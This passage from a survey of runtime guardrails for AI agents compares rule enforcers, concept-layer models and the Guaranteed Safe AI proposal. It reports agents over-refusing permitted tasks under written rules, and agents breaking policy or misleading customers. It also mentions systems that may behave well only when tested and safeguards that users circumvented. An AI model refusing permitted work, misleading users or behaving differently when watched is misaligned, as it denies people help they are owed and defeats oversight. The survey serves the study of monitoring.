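| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
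| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

A working enforcer should score 100% on the rules it enforces, so the perfect scores confirm that the software works, but they are weak evidence that the rules capture everything in the shop's policy.

The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, since a guardrail only takes options away. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, which counts a task as failed if the agent broke a rule to complete it. Rejections also help agents recover. In one run, Qwen3-8B tried to open an order before identifying the customer. After Agent-C rejected the call, the model looked the customer up by name and postcode and finished the task.

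On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed more tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%), but with AgentSpec it followed the policy in only 79.3% of tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so AgentSpec's lower scores may partly reflect how they translated the policy. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B down, from an average of 333 seconds per ordinary task without a guardrail to 480 seconds. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard.

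All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules without a check. In a similar test by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. A company that must prevent every wrong refund would still want the check.

### Triggers, predicates and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a simpler rule language. Each rule consists of a triggering event, a list of predicates and a response. For example, one rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient isn't a family member, the software pauses and asks the user. Rules can also have the software stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

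The predicates are short Python functions, which makes the language easy to extend to new kinds of agent. For example, a rule that stops a household robot from pouring water onto the wrong objects uses a list of objects that may get wet. A predicate can also use the agent's earlier actions, but someone has to program that by hand, whereas Agent-C has "before" and "after" built in.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

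- A coding agent received 750 risky instructions and wrote a program in response to 422 of them. In 58 cases the program didn't contain the requested flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364, or 91%, although people who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 of them harmless.
- A simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without AgentSpec and none with it. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
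- A simulated self-driving system complied with the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

The rules added only milliseconds to each decision. But Wang and colleagues wrote them from the risk descriptions in these same tests, so the results are better evidence of what the rule language can express than of how the rules would handle unfamiliar risks.

### Warning before a rule is broken

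A monitor enforcing the rule "don't leave the stove unattended for more than ten minutes" gives little warning if it reacts only in the tenth minute. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) therefore estimates the risk in advance. It uses predicates to sort an agent's situations into a finite set of states and counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. The result is a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard raises an alert when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ.

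Here is an example with three states and invented counts. In "away", the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for less than ten minutes. In "off", someone has turned the stove off and the run ends safely. In "hazard", the ten minutes have passed. The recordings contain 97 steps that begin in "away":

| Next state | Count | Count plus 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away | 57 | 58 | 58% |
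| Off | 31 | 32 | 32% |
| Hazard | 9 | 10 | 10% |

ProbGuard adds 1 to each count so that it doesn't treat a possible event as impossible just because the recordings lack it. If p is the probability of staying safe from "away", then

p = 0.58p + 0.32, so p = 0.32/0.42 ≈ 76%.

The monitor raises no alert when θ is 0.7, but when θ is 0.9 it raises one as soon as the agent leaves the kitchen.

One weakness is that the estimate in this example is 76% whether the agent left ten seconds or nine minutes ago, because both situations belong to the same state. An extra predicate such as "away for more than five minutes" would separate them, but someone has to think to add it.

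In household tasks, an agent that used GPT-4o-mini either stopped at an alert or received the warning as text and could change its plan.

| Response to an alert | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

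Stopping the agent makes it safe mainly by preventing it from finishing tasks. Warning it at θ = 0.9 results in both greater safety and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. But the model can ignore the warning, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

The same researchers also tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and doesn't use a language model. They measured how long before a violation the first alert came in seven scenarios, and how often the monitor raised an alert during safe drives.

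| θ | Median warning | Shortest and longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2 s | 0.01 s, 15.8 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9.3 s | 0.01 s, 23.0 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 15.8 s | 0.8 s, 38.7 s | 100% |

The longest warning times do not by themselves show that the monitor is useful, because a monitor that always raised an alert would warn just as early. At the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The other four came 6 to 16 seconds before it, enough time to brake.

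The researchers built each Markov chain from only 30 recorded runs. They calculate that they would need between 185 and about 1,000 runs for driving, and between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks, to be 95% confident that the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. This guarantee would not cover errors from a poor choice of states.

### Separating the agent's duties from its environment's

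Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. A refund rule might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If something goes wrong, the record shows whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, which would make it easier to tell bad behaviour by the agent from a fault in its environment.

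Both halves are temporal-logic formulas over tool calls, results, permissions and running totals. Suppose the guarantee requires an approval before any refund and limits each refund to $42. If the agent has an approval but proposes a $50 refund, the monitor blocks the call and reports the broken rule to the agent. The program can also check old recordings against the same rules.

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The table gives averages.

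| Method | Completed permitted tasks | Blocked forbidden tasks | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Written instructions made the agent refuse many requests that the policy allowed, and it did so more often as the policy grew. With ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks. The instructions' effectiveness also depended on the model's ability to follow them. With a weaker version of Gemini, they blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%.

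Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the open-source monitoring software from which ContrAgent was developed, so they have an interest in the result.

A monitor counts every violation alike, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs in which Claude 3.7 had successfully completed customer-service tasks. In 97–99% of them, the model had written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all four attempts without a violation was zero with this rule included, and 59%, 26% and 19% in the three settings with it excluded. A company might not care at all about violations of this rule.

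### Rules about meaning

A program cannot exactly check a rule that depends on what words mean. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) compares three rules for an assistant. A program can check exactly whether the day's transfers to one person exceed a limit, and whether the assistant has sent anything since the user revoked its access. The third rule, "never email personal information to someone who isn't on the approved list", requires a fallible judge to decide whether a text contains personal information.

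The rule "Do not mislead the customer" is even harder to check. An agent can make every tool call correctly and then give the customer a false reason for refusing a refund. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a monitor with a computer-checked proof of correctness, acknowledges that no check on an agent's tools can catch harm in its reply. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, also does not cover rules about what an agent may say.

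Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that ordinary code couldn't enforce: those about tone, made-up information, following a set procedure, and common sense. Sometimes an engineer can replace such a rule with a more precise one. For the rule "do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it", they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is easy to enforce, but a customer who asks for compensation by writing "I want my money back" would get none. Another option is to show fixed text for important messages, such as the summary after a cancellation, so that the model can't misstate them. For the remaining requirements, a second language model can act as a judge, though it makes errors.

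### One tool with many effects

Unlike a refund tool, which does one thing, a tool that runs Python code can sort a list or delete a company's files under the same call name. To enforce "never delete customer records", a monitor has to determine what the program will do, which brings back the grounding problem. AgentSpec's rules for code search the program's text for signs of risk, such as a request to a website that isn't on an approved list. The AgentSpec paper describes one such check as a sufficient initial safeguard that an analysis of how data moves through the program could improve.

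This makes broad assistants much harder to constrain than a booking agent. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety tests for agents. Five of the 25 sets for agents with a narrow job included checkable rules that applied to all the agent's tasks, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. Many required the agent to behave sensibly without defining what that meant. An engineer can narrow the problem by replacing the general tool with several specific ones, but the agent can then do fewer things.

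### Rules that a language model wrote

Companies have long policy documents but few people who can translate them into temporal logic, so researchers have used language models to do it. The results vary widely.

| Author of the rules | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, for AgentSpec | Risky code | Flagged 87.3% |
| OpenAI's o1, for AgentSpec | Household hazards | 95.6% precision, 71.0% recall |
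| OpenAI's o1, for AgentSpec | Illegal driving | Prevented it in 5 of 8 scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for Agent-C | Shop tasks with Qwen3-8B | 100% followed the policy, 42.1% completed, the same as with hand-written rules |
| A language model with human review, for ContrAgent | Recorded forbidden actions | Caught 75.1% |

The household figures in *AgentSpec* are unclear. The abstract gives 95.6% as the precision, the share of alarms that are justified, but the results table gives the same number as the share of risky scenarios in which the rules stepped in, which would be the recall. The rules therefore missed either 29% of the hazards or about 4%.

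Claude's perfect score also calls for some caution. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude a complete example rule and a list of the available database functions, so much of the task was already done. Its rules contained unnecessary checks, and the test covered only one agent in one shop. Two sets of rules can score the same on 115 tasks and still differ in situations the tasks don't include.

Software can find some mistakes in the rules before an agent runs. ContrAgent checks for rules that can't all hold at once, which could have exposed a conflict like the one between Waymo's rules for staying stopped and getting out of the way. *NOMOS* describes related work in which a program detects rules that conflict or have no effect. But these checks would pass a rule that limits refunds to $500 when the policy limit is $50, because the rule is consistent. *LEANGUARD* has the same gap because its proof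 doesn't cover mistakes made in writing the rules, which a language model helped to draft and people corrected.

ContrAgent translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original policy. Someone who knows the refund policy but no logic can make this comparison, provided the translation back is accurate. Testing the rules on recorded runs, as Esterle and colleagues did with traffic rules and human driving, can expose errors that both the model and the reviewer missed.

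## Language models with a readable concept layer

A check on tool calls can't detect whether an agent's reply misleads the customer, because that depends on what the words mean. The language model computes something about meaning as it produces each word, but in vectors that nobody can read. Several groups have therefore built a concept layer into the model, so that "harmful request" or "complaint about the price" becomes a value that a person can look up and a rule can refer to. This is harder than building one for a bird classifier, because no list of concepts comes close to covering everything people write about.

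### Sorting reviews by 248 concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) start with classification in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. One task is to decide whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. They asked ChatGPT which concepts are typical of each class and got 248, such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors".

Asking a language model about every concept in all 560,000 training reviews would take about 139 million queries, so a small network scores the concepts instead. It turns each review and each concept name into a vector, and the product of the two vectors is the concept's score. A correction step then sets the score to zero if the concept comes from the wrong class's list. This correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary model. On all four datasets, the corrected model was at most 0.6 percentage points behind the ordinary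 one.

The correction has a side effect that matters for rules. "Overpriced" comes from the negative list, so an enthusiastic review that mentions high prices gets a zero for it. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review", and its value carries more information about the verdict than its name suggests. This resembles leakage, except that the training labels cause it. People who saw the texts that activated a unit most strongly rated the match with its name at 4.12 out of 5 on average, against 2.75 for an earlier approach. But those texts are the least likely to expose this kind of error.

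Sun and colleagues also switched off the "overpriced" unit, which changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A second model found a complaint about price in 79% of these reviews. In the rest, either the second model missed the complaint or the unit had responded to something other than price.

### Why text generation needs an unlabelled channel

A language model writes text by scoring every token in its vocabulary and using the scores to pick the next one. Knowing that an article is about sport narrows the choice only a little, so Sun and colleagues added unlabelled units alongside the concept units, like the side channels in bird classifiers. Both sets of units take the last internal vector of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, as input, and one linear layer turns their combined output into token scores. The named concepts are just the labels of each dataset,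 such as world, sport, business and technology for news.

The linear layer could bypass the concept units if the unlabelled units carried the same information. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train a small classifier to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while training those units so that the classifier assigns equal probability to every concept.

They then tested whether the concepts control the text. They set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a separate model predicts the text poorly.

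| Texts | Matched the chosen concept, without → with the extra training | Perplexity, ordinary → concept model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 57% → 82% | 84.7 → 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 69% → 95% | 6.6 → 13.0 |
| News | 52% → 85% | 12.5 → 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 21% → 76% | 41.5 → 37.6 |

The extra training clearly works, but perplexity got worse on three of the four datasets and nearly doubled on Yelp, an increase of about one bit of surprise per token. Sun and colleagues still describe the fluency as similar to the ordinary model's, and point out that broken text can reach a perplexity of about 500. The tests cover only narrow kinds of text, so they are weak evidence about how much the layer would harm a general-purpose model.

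Setting a concept this way is an unreliable way to enforce a rule. Even after the extra training, between one text in 20 and one in four did not match the chosen concept. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four named units, two that detect harmless and harmful requests and two that produce harmless and toxic replies. It classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. A few lines of code could implement the rule "if the request is harmful, switch on the harmless reply". The chatbot would almost always detect the harmful request, but if the same rate held, its reply would not follow the setting about 9% of the time. The unit for toxic replies also gives anyone who can edit the activations an easy way to produce them.

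### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 named concepts

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B. It is about the same size as the Llama model above, but Guide Labs trained it from scratch with the concept layer in place and gave it more than 33,000 named concepts. It is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens in a passage instead of always predicting the next one.

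Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company made the concept list. Software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into concepts. It then trained an annotator, which labelled more than a trillion tokens of text. The concepts range from broad themes such as politics to narrow ones such as counting ranked-choice ballots, and also cover tone.

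Guide Labs checked a sample of 100 concepts by showing people the words most typical of each. In 55% of the responses, people recognised a concept in the words, and in 17% they found the words incoherent. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated possible names without knowing who wrote them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The automatic naming is therefore good, but some of the concepts have no clear meaning, and a rule that mentions one of them would be unclear too.

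The concept layer sits just before the token scores. It splits the model's last internal vector h into three parts:

h = k + u + r

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns during training, and r is the remainder. A token's score is the product of h and that token's vector, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and r.

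This makes some audits easy. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the concepts that contributed most to part of the reply include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". An auditor can see that the model used sensible topics. But the same topics would fit a reply that told the user to buy the stock with all their savings, so a rule against reckless advice would need concepts for what the reply recommends as well as its subject.

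### How much of a prediction the names explain

In the equation, r is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original vector and the layer doesn't remove any information. In a strict bottleneck, the policy would receive only k. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

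Training drops r at random so that the model learns to depend on it less. Guide Labs also tried leaving r out entirely, but the model lost too much capability, which is another example of the information gap. The company therefore kept r and accepted that the model uses some unexplained information.

In the finished model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the token scores. This published figure is therefore an upper limit on the named concepts' share. For example, if named concepts add 2 to a token's score, unnamed concepts add 5 and the remainder adds 1, then concepts contribute 87.5% of the score, but named concepts contribute only 25%.

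People can sometimes name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling, one for typing errors and one for "you" in six languages. Such discoveries help an auditor, but nobody can write a rule that uses one of these concepts until someone has identified it.

A named concept may also carry information that its name doesn't describe, a problem called leakage. To guard against this, Guide Labs feeds the model the true concept values during training instead of its own predictions. Because true values aren't available when people use the model, Guide Labs went from using them every time at the start of training to about half the time by the end of the main run, and never by the end of a shorter second run. A separate penalty discourages overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but it measures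 only linear overlap, which rose sharply in the last third of the main run.

A forum post about the model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels might only make it look interpretable, with concepts that have no real effect on its decisions. In this architecture, each active concept does change the token scores by a known amount, which answers part of the objection. The harder part remains, because the decisive information can be in u, in r or in the exact value of a named concept.

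### What the concept layer costs in capability

Guide Labs measured the concept layer's effect on performance most directly in small models. It trained ordinary models and otherwise similar ones with a concept layer, each type at four levels of compute, and fitted curves relating compute to prediction error. It concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89% in a model with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling.

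The curves should be read with some caution. Error fell faster with added computing power in the models with concepts than in those without, but Guide Labs attributes this partly to the list of 33,000 concepts overloading the smallest models. Steerling used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of these experiments, and its error was 2.72, slightly higher than the 2.61 the curves predicted.

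According to Guide Labs, the full-size Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of other developers' open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is respectable, but those models also differ from Steerling in data and training method, so the gap could come from any of these differences or from the concept layer.

Some of Steerling's early weaknesses were unrelated to concepts. After the main run, it scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and 14.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guide Labs blames a shortage of mathematics and code in the training data and a training schedule that hid too many tokens. In a short trial with better data and a schedule that hid fewer tokens, the scores rose to 41.6% and 32.8%.

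### Turning a concept up or down

Adding a concept's vector to Steerling's internal vectors while the model generates text steers it towards that concept. Guide Labs tested this with 72 random concepts on a late checkpoint from the main training run. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for quality and for how strongly the concept was present.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
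|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Adding the vector made the concept more prominent than asking for it did, but reduced quality so much that asking worked better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributed this to the absence of such changes in the model's training, and added a steering phase to the second run.

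A constraint usually requires keeping a concept out. A concept lowers the scores of some tokens, so subtracting its contribution from every token score makes those tokens more likely. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for publishing this way, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company's fix is to lower only the scores of tokens whose scores the concept raises.

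Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies suppression to safety. An operator finds the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppresses them without retraining the model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) says that such control can replace thousands of safety training examples. Examples of successful repairs show that an operator can fix a known failure quickly, but to show that the model obeys a rule, Guide Labs would need the failure rate on new requests, including ones that describe the same device in other words. Since June 2026, the company has offered an instruction-following version of the model by invitation, in a product that *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents as a research preview.

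### Named concepts in the training signal

Developers can also put named concepts into the signal that trains a language model, rather than into the model itself. Many models learn from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna and colleagues (2025) make the reward model predict named concepts first and compute the reward from them. Because concept labels are expensive, their method requests the labels estimated to be most informative. They report that the model learns concepts faster this way and predicts preferences just as accurately.

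A developer could then see that the reward puts too much weight on, say, confident wording, and correct it before training begins. Readable rewards had the same advantage for the Atari agents in Skiing and Kangaroo, but they don't enforce a rule in either case.

### Two requests with the same code

A third approach leaves an ordinary language model unchanged and reads features out of it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers hope many features will match something a person can name.

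Li and Shen tested whether a few such features are enough to decide how a model should respond. Each test case consists of a situation, the applicable policy and the recorded evidence. A controller receives only the policy text and a short code that records which of the selected features are on. It chooses whether the model should ask for clarification, decline or assist, and the model then writes the reply. Li and Shen selected features by how much each one alone improved decisions on a separate set of cases, regardless of whether anyone could name it.

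In one pair of cases, the policy for messages about accommodations for disabled people is to assist with scheduling and referrals but decline to fabricate medical documents. The first request is for a respectful acknowledgement, accessible meeting formats and a referral to the right office. The second is for a fake letter from a clinician to get an approval without review. In SmolLM2, a small open model, both selected features are off in both cases, so both have the code 00. The table gives the losses, from 0 to 1, based on human ratings of the replies.

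| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fake clinician's letter | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With the full description, a controller would assist with the first request and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.050. With the code, the controller must treat both alike, and its best option is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. The difference of 0.2625 is the information gap for this pair. Li and Shen picked the pair after looking at the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

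### The measured gaps

Li and Shen collected human ratings for 528 replies, one for each of the three choices in 176 cases. Two people rated each reply from 0 to 3 for safety, adherence to the policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality, and resolved 100 of the disagreements together. Language models scored the other results. All the gaps below are for controllers that also had the policy text. Most rows cover two sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values.

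| Model | Scored by | Cases | Features | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | People | 96, all from new policy areas | 2 | 0.1166 and 0.1082 |
| SmolLM2 | People | 80, some from areas used to select features | 2 | 0.0345 and 0.0353 |
| SmolLM2 | Language model | Two sets of 96 | 2 | 0.043 to 0.102 |
| Phi-4-mini | Language model | Two sets of 96 | 2 | 0.033 to 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Language model | 96 | 2 | 0.137 |
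| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Language model | 96 | 16 | 0.039 |

The first row is the most informative, because people did the rating and the policy areas were new. In that row, the lowest possible loss rose by more than 60%, from 0.186 with the full description to 0.303 with the first autoencoder's features. The table doesn't rank the models, because they wrote their replies under different conditions and the scoring rules differed. Automatic and human scores for SmolLM2 agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.38. For these reasons, the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

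Most of the loss is in adherence to the policy. When Li and Shen repeated the calculation on the 96 new cases, the gap was about 0.20 using only the ratings for policy adherence and 0.03 to 0.05 using only those for safety. One likely reason is that a controller with poor information can often stay safe by declining, but it then refuses people whom the policy says to help.

Two on/off features can be enough, because they allow four codes and only three are needed to identify the best of the three choices. But the selected features don't group the cases by which choice is best.

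Adding features closes the measured gap. With the first SmolLM2 autoencoder and human ratings on the new cases, the gap falls from 0.117 with two features to 0.065 with eight, 0.016 with sixteen and zero with 32. But with that many features, almost every case may have its own code, so a lookup table can be perfect on these cases and still give no guidance on the next request. In one of the Phi tests, 32 features gave 96 different codes for 96 cases, and 97% of those codes had not occurred among the cases used to select the features.

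A usable controller therefore needs a rule simple enough to cover new codes, but restricting it to simple rules adds loss. In a Qwen2.5 test with 16 features and no policy text, Li and Shen measured all three sources of excess loss. Missing information added 0.060, the restriction to simple weighted rules added 0.047, and imperfect fitting added 0.022.

### Three cases that conflict only together

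Li and Shen's three states, which conflict although any two of them share a best choice, could be these three requests with the same code:

| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing, but a general answer would help | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The purpose is doubtful | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The policy allows help but forbids further questions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The stories are invented, but the numbers are Li and Shen's. Every choice is wrong for one of the three requests.

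Choosing at random doesn't solve this. If the controller asks with probability a, declines with probability d and assists with probability s, the expected losses of the three requests are d, s and a. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more. Giving each choice a probability of 1/3 keeps the largest expected loss as small as possible.

Li and Shen prove that the smallest conflicting groups never contain more cases than there are choices, so with three choices an auditor needs to check only pairs and triples. For 96 cases, that means 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples, which a computer can check easily. It's unclear how often such conflicts occur in practice. Li and Shen constructed this one, and a candidate they found among natural requests disappeared when they retested it.

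### Where a rule over features can bind

A controller can enforce a rule written over features only where those features distinguish the cases the rule should treat differently. "Never help to fabricate a document" is a clear rule, but a controller that receives 00 for both the fake letter and the referral has to decline both or assist with both. The shield that couldn't distinguish a divided highway from an ordinary street had the same limitation.

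Readable names don't remove this difficulty, and they can hide it. A model with 33,000 named concepts can probably separate far more cases than two on/off features can. But a request for a genuine medical letter and a request for a forged one share most of their topics, and they may differ only in a single phrase about avoiding review. If no named concept responds to that phrase, the phrase may still affect the model's output through the unnamed concepts or the remainder, where the rule doesn't apply.

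Engineers can test for this before they rely on a rule by collecting requests that the rule should treat differently, especially similar ones, and checking whether any share a code. If some do, the engineers need to add a feature that tells those requests apart.

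## The proposal to verify advanced AI against a world model

Constraining a powerful, general AI system would require an explicit state far richer than a few features. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking such a system's actions against a mathematical model of the world it acts in. The check would work much like the shield for the water tank, but the model might describe a power grid or human biology. The paper defines the approach and argues for it but reports no experiments. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

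They consider testing alone insufficient for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

### Three parts and their levels

The proposal has three parts:

- The *world model* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns the possible next states and observations with their probabilities.
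- The *safety specification* scores a policy between 0 and 1 according to what it would do in that model. The score could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
- The *verifier* computes or bounds the score and produces evidence that other people can check.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the score lies in a permitted range.

The world model may return several probability distributions for the same action when nobody knows which one is right. Suppose an AI system proposes a new pricing plan for a power grid. Engineers know how often the equipment fails but not how customers will react, so the world model returns one distribution for each possible reaction. Across these, the probability of a blackout might range from 0.1% to 0.4%. The verifier uses the worst case, so the plan passes if the limit is 0.5% and fails if it is 0.3%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour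 this way because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and accurate.

The AI system that proposes actions can remain a black box. The paper suggests that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable policy. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

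| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Test templates with random details |
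| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic whose terms neural networks ground | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
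| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

According to the paper, strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level in one column doesn't make up for a low level in another. The school bus rule is a level 4 specification if a trained detector supplies "arm-out", and even a level 10 proof about the rule would not show whether the detector is right.

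### The predicates for a DNA synthesiser

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. It must reject any sequence that someone could use to produce a pathogen or a toxin, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model has to relate molecular structure to disease. The main rule is short:

*always (if make(s), then risk(s) < limit)*

The predicate make(s) is as easy to ground as a refund call, because an order is a string of letters. The predicate risk(s) is hard to ground, because a sequence can cause harm in many ways.

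Nora Ammann, a co-author, suggests a narrower test in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A virus has to enter human cells to infect someone, so the test compares every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells:

*if make(s), then for every protein p that s encodes and every human surface protein h, not enables-entry(p, h)*

Each comparison would require a model of only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. The rule is deliberately too strict, and Ammann notes that it would block some helpful gene therapies. It also covers only part of the specification, because some toxins do harm without helping a virus enter a cell. Engineers would have to add predicates for those toxins, which they could do only if someone noticed the predicates were missing.

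Steve Omohundro, another co-author, proposes a simpler rule in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of safe sequences, and the machine would make nothing else:

*always (if make(s), then on-list(s))*

A program can check this by comparing strings. The board makes the biological judgement, and researchers can't produce a new sequence until the board has approved it.

### A definition of harm

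For broader rules, Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm based on a causal model, which represents what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Every outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and every situation has a default value for what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

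Suppose an AI system prescribes drug A and the patient's outcome has a value of 0.4, while drug B would have led to 0.7. Drug A caused harm if the default is 0.6, but not if the default is 0.3 because such patients usually do badly. A program can apply the definition only after someone has chosen the values and the default and modelled what drug B would have done. The authors call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that using it in a complex world model would be very hard.

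A simpler stand-in for harm, such as the number of hospital visits, may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it. For example, the system could reduce hospital visits by discouraging sick people from going.

### ARIA's £59 million programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is paying for an attempt to build these tools. Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original aim, in early 2024, was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas:

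- *Scaffolding* would provide languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs.
- *Machine learning* would use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train verifiable systems.
- *Applications* would try the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning area, which had a budget of £18 million. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was advancing faster than expected, so many of the abilities that team would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. The £18 million went to the tools instead.

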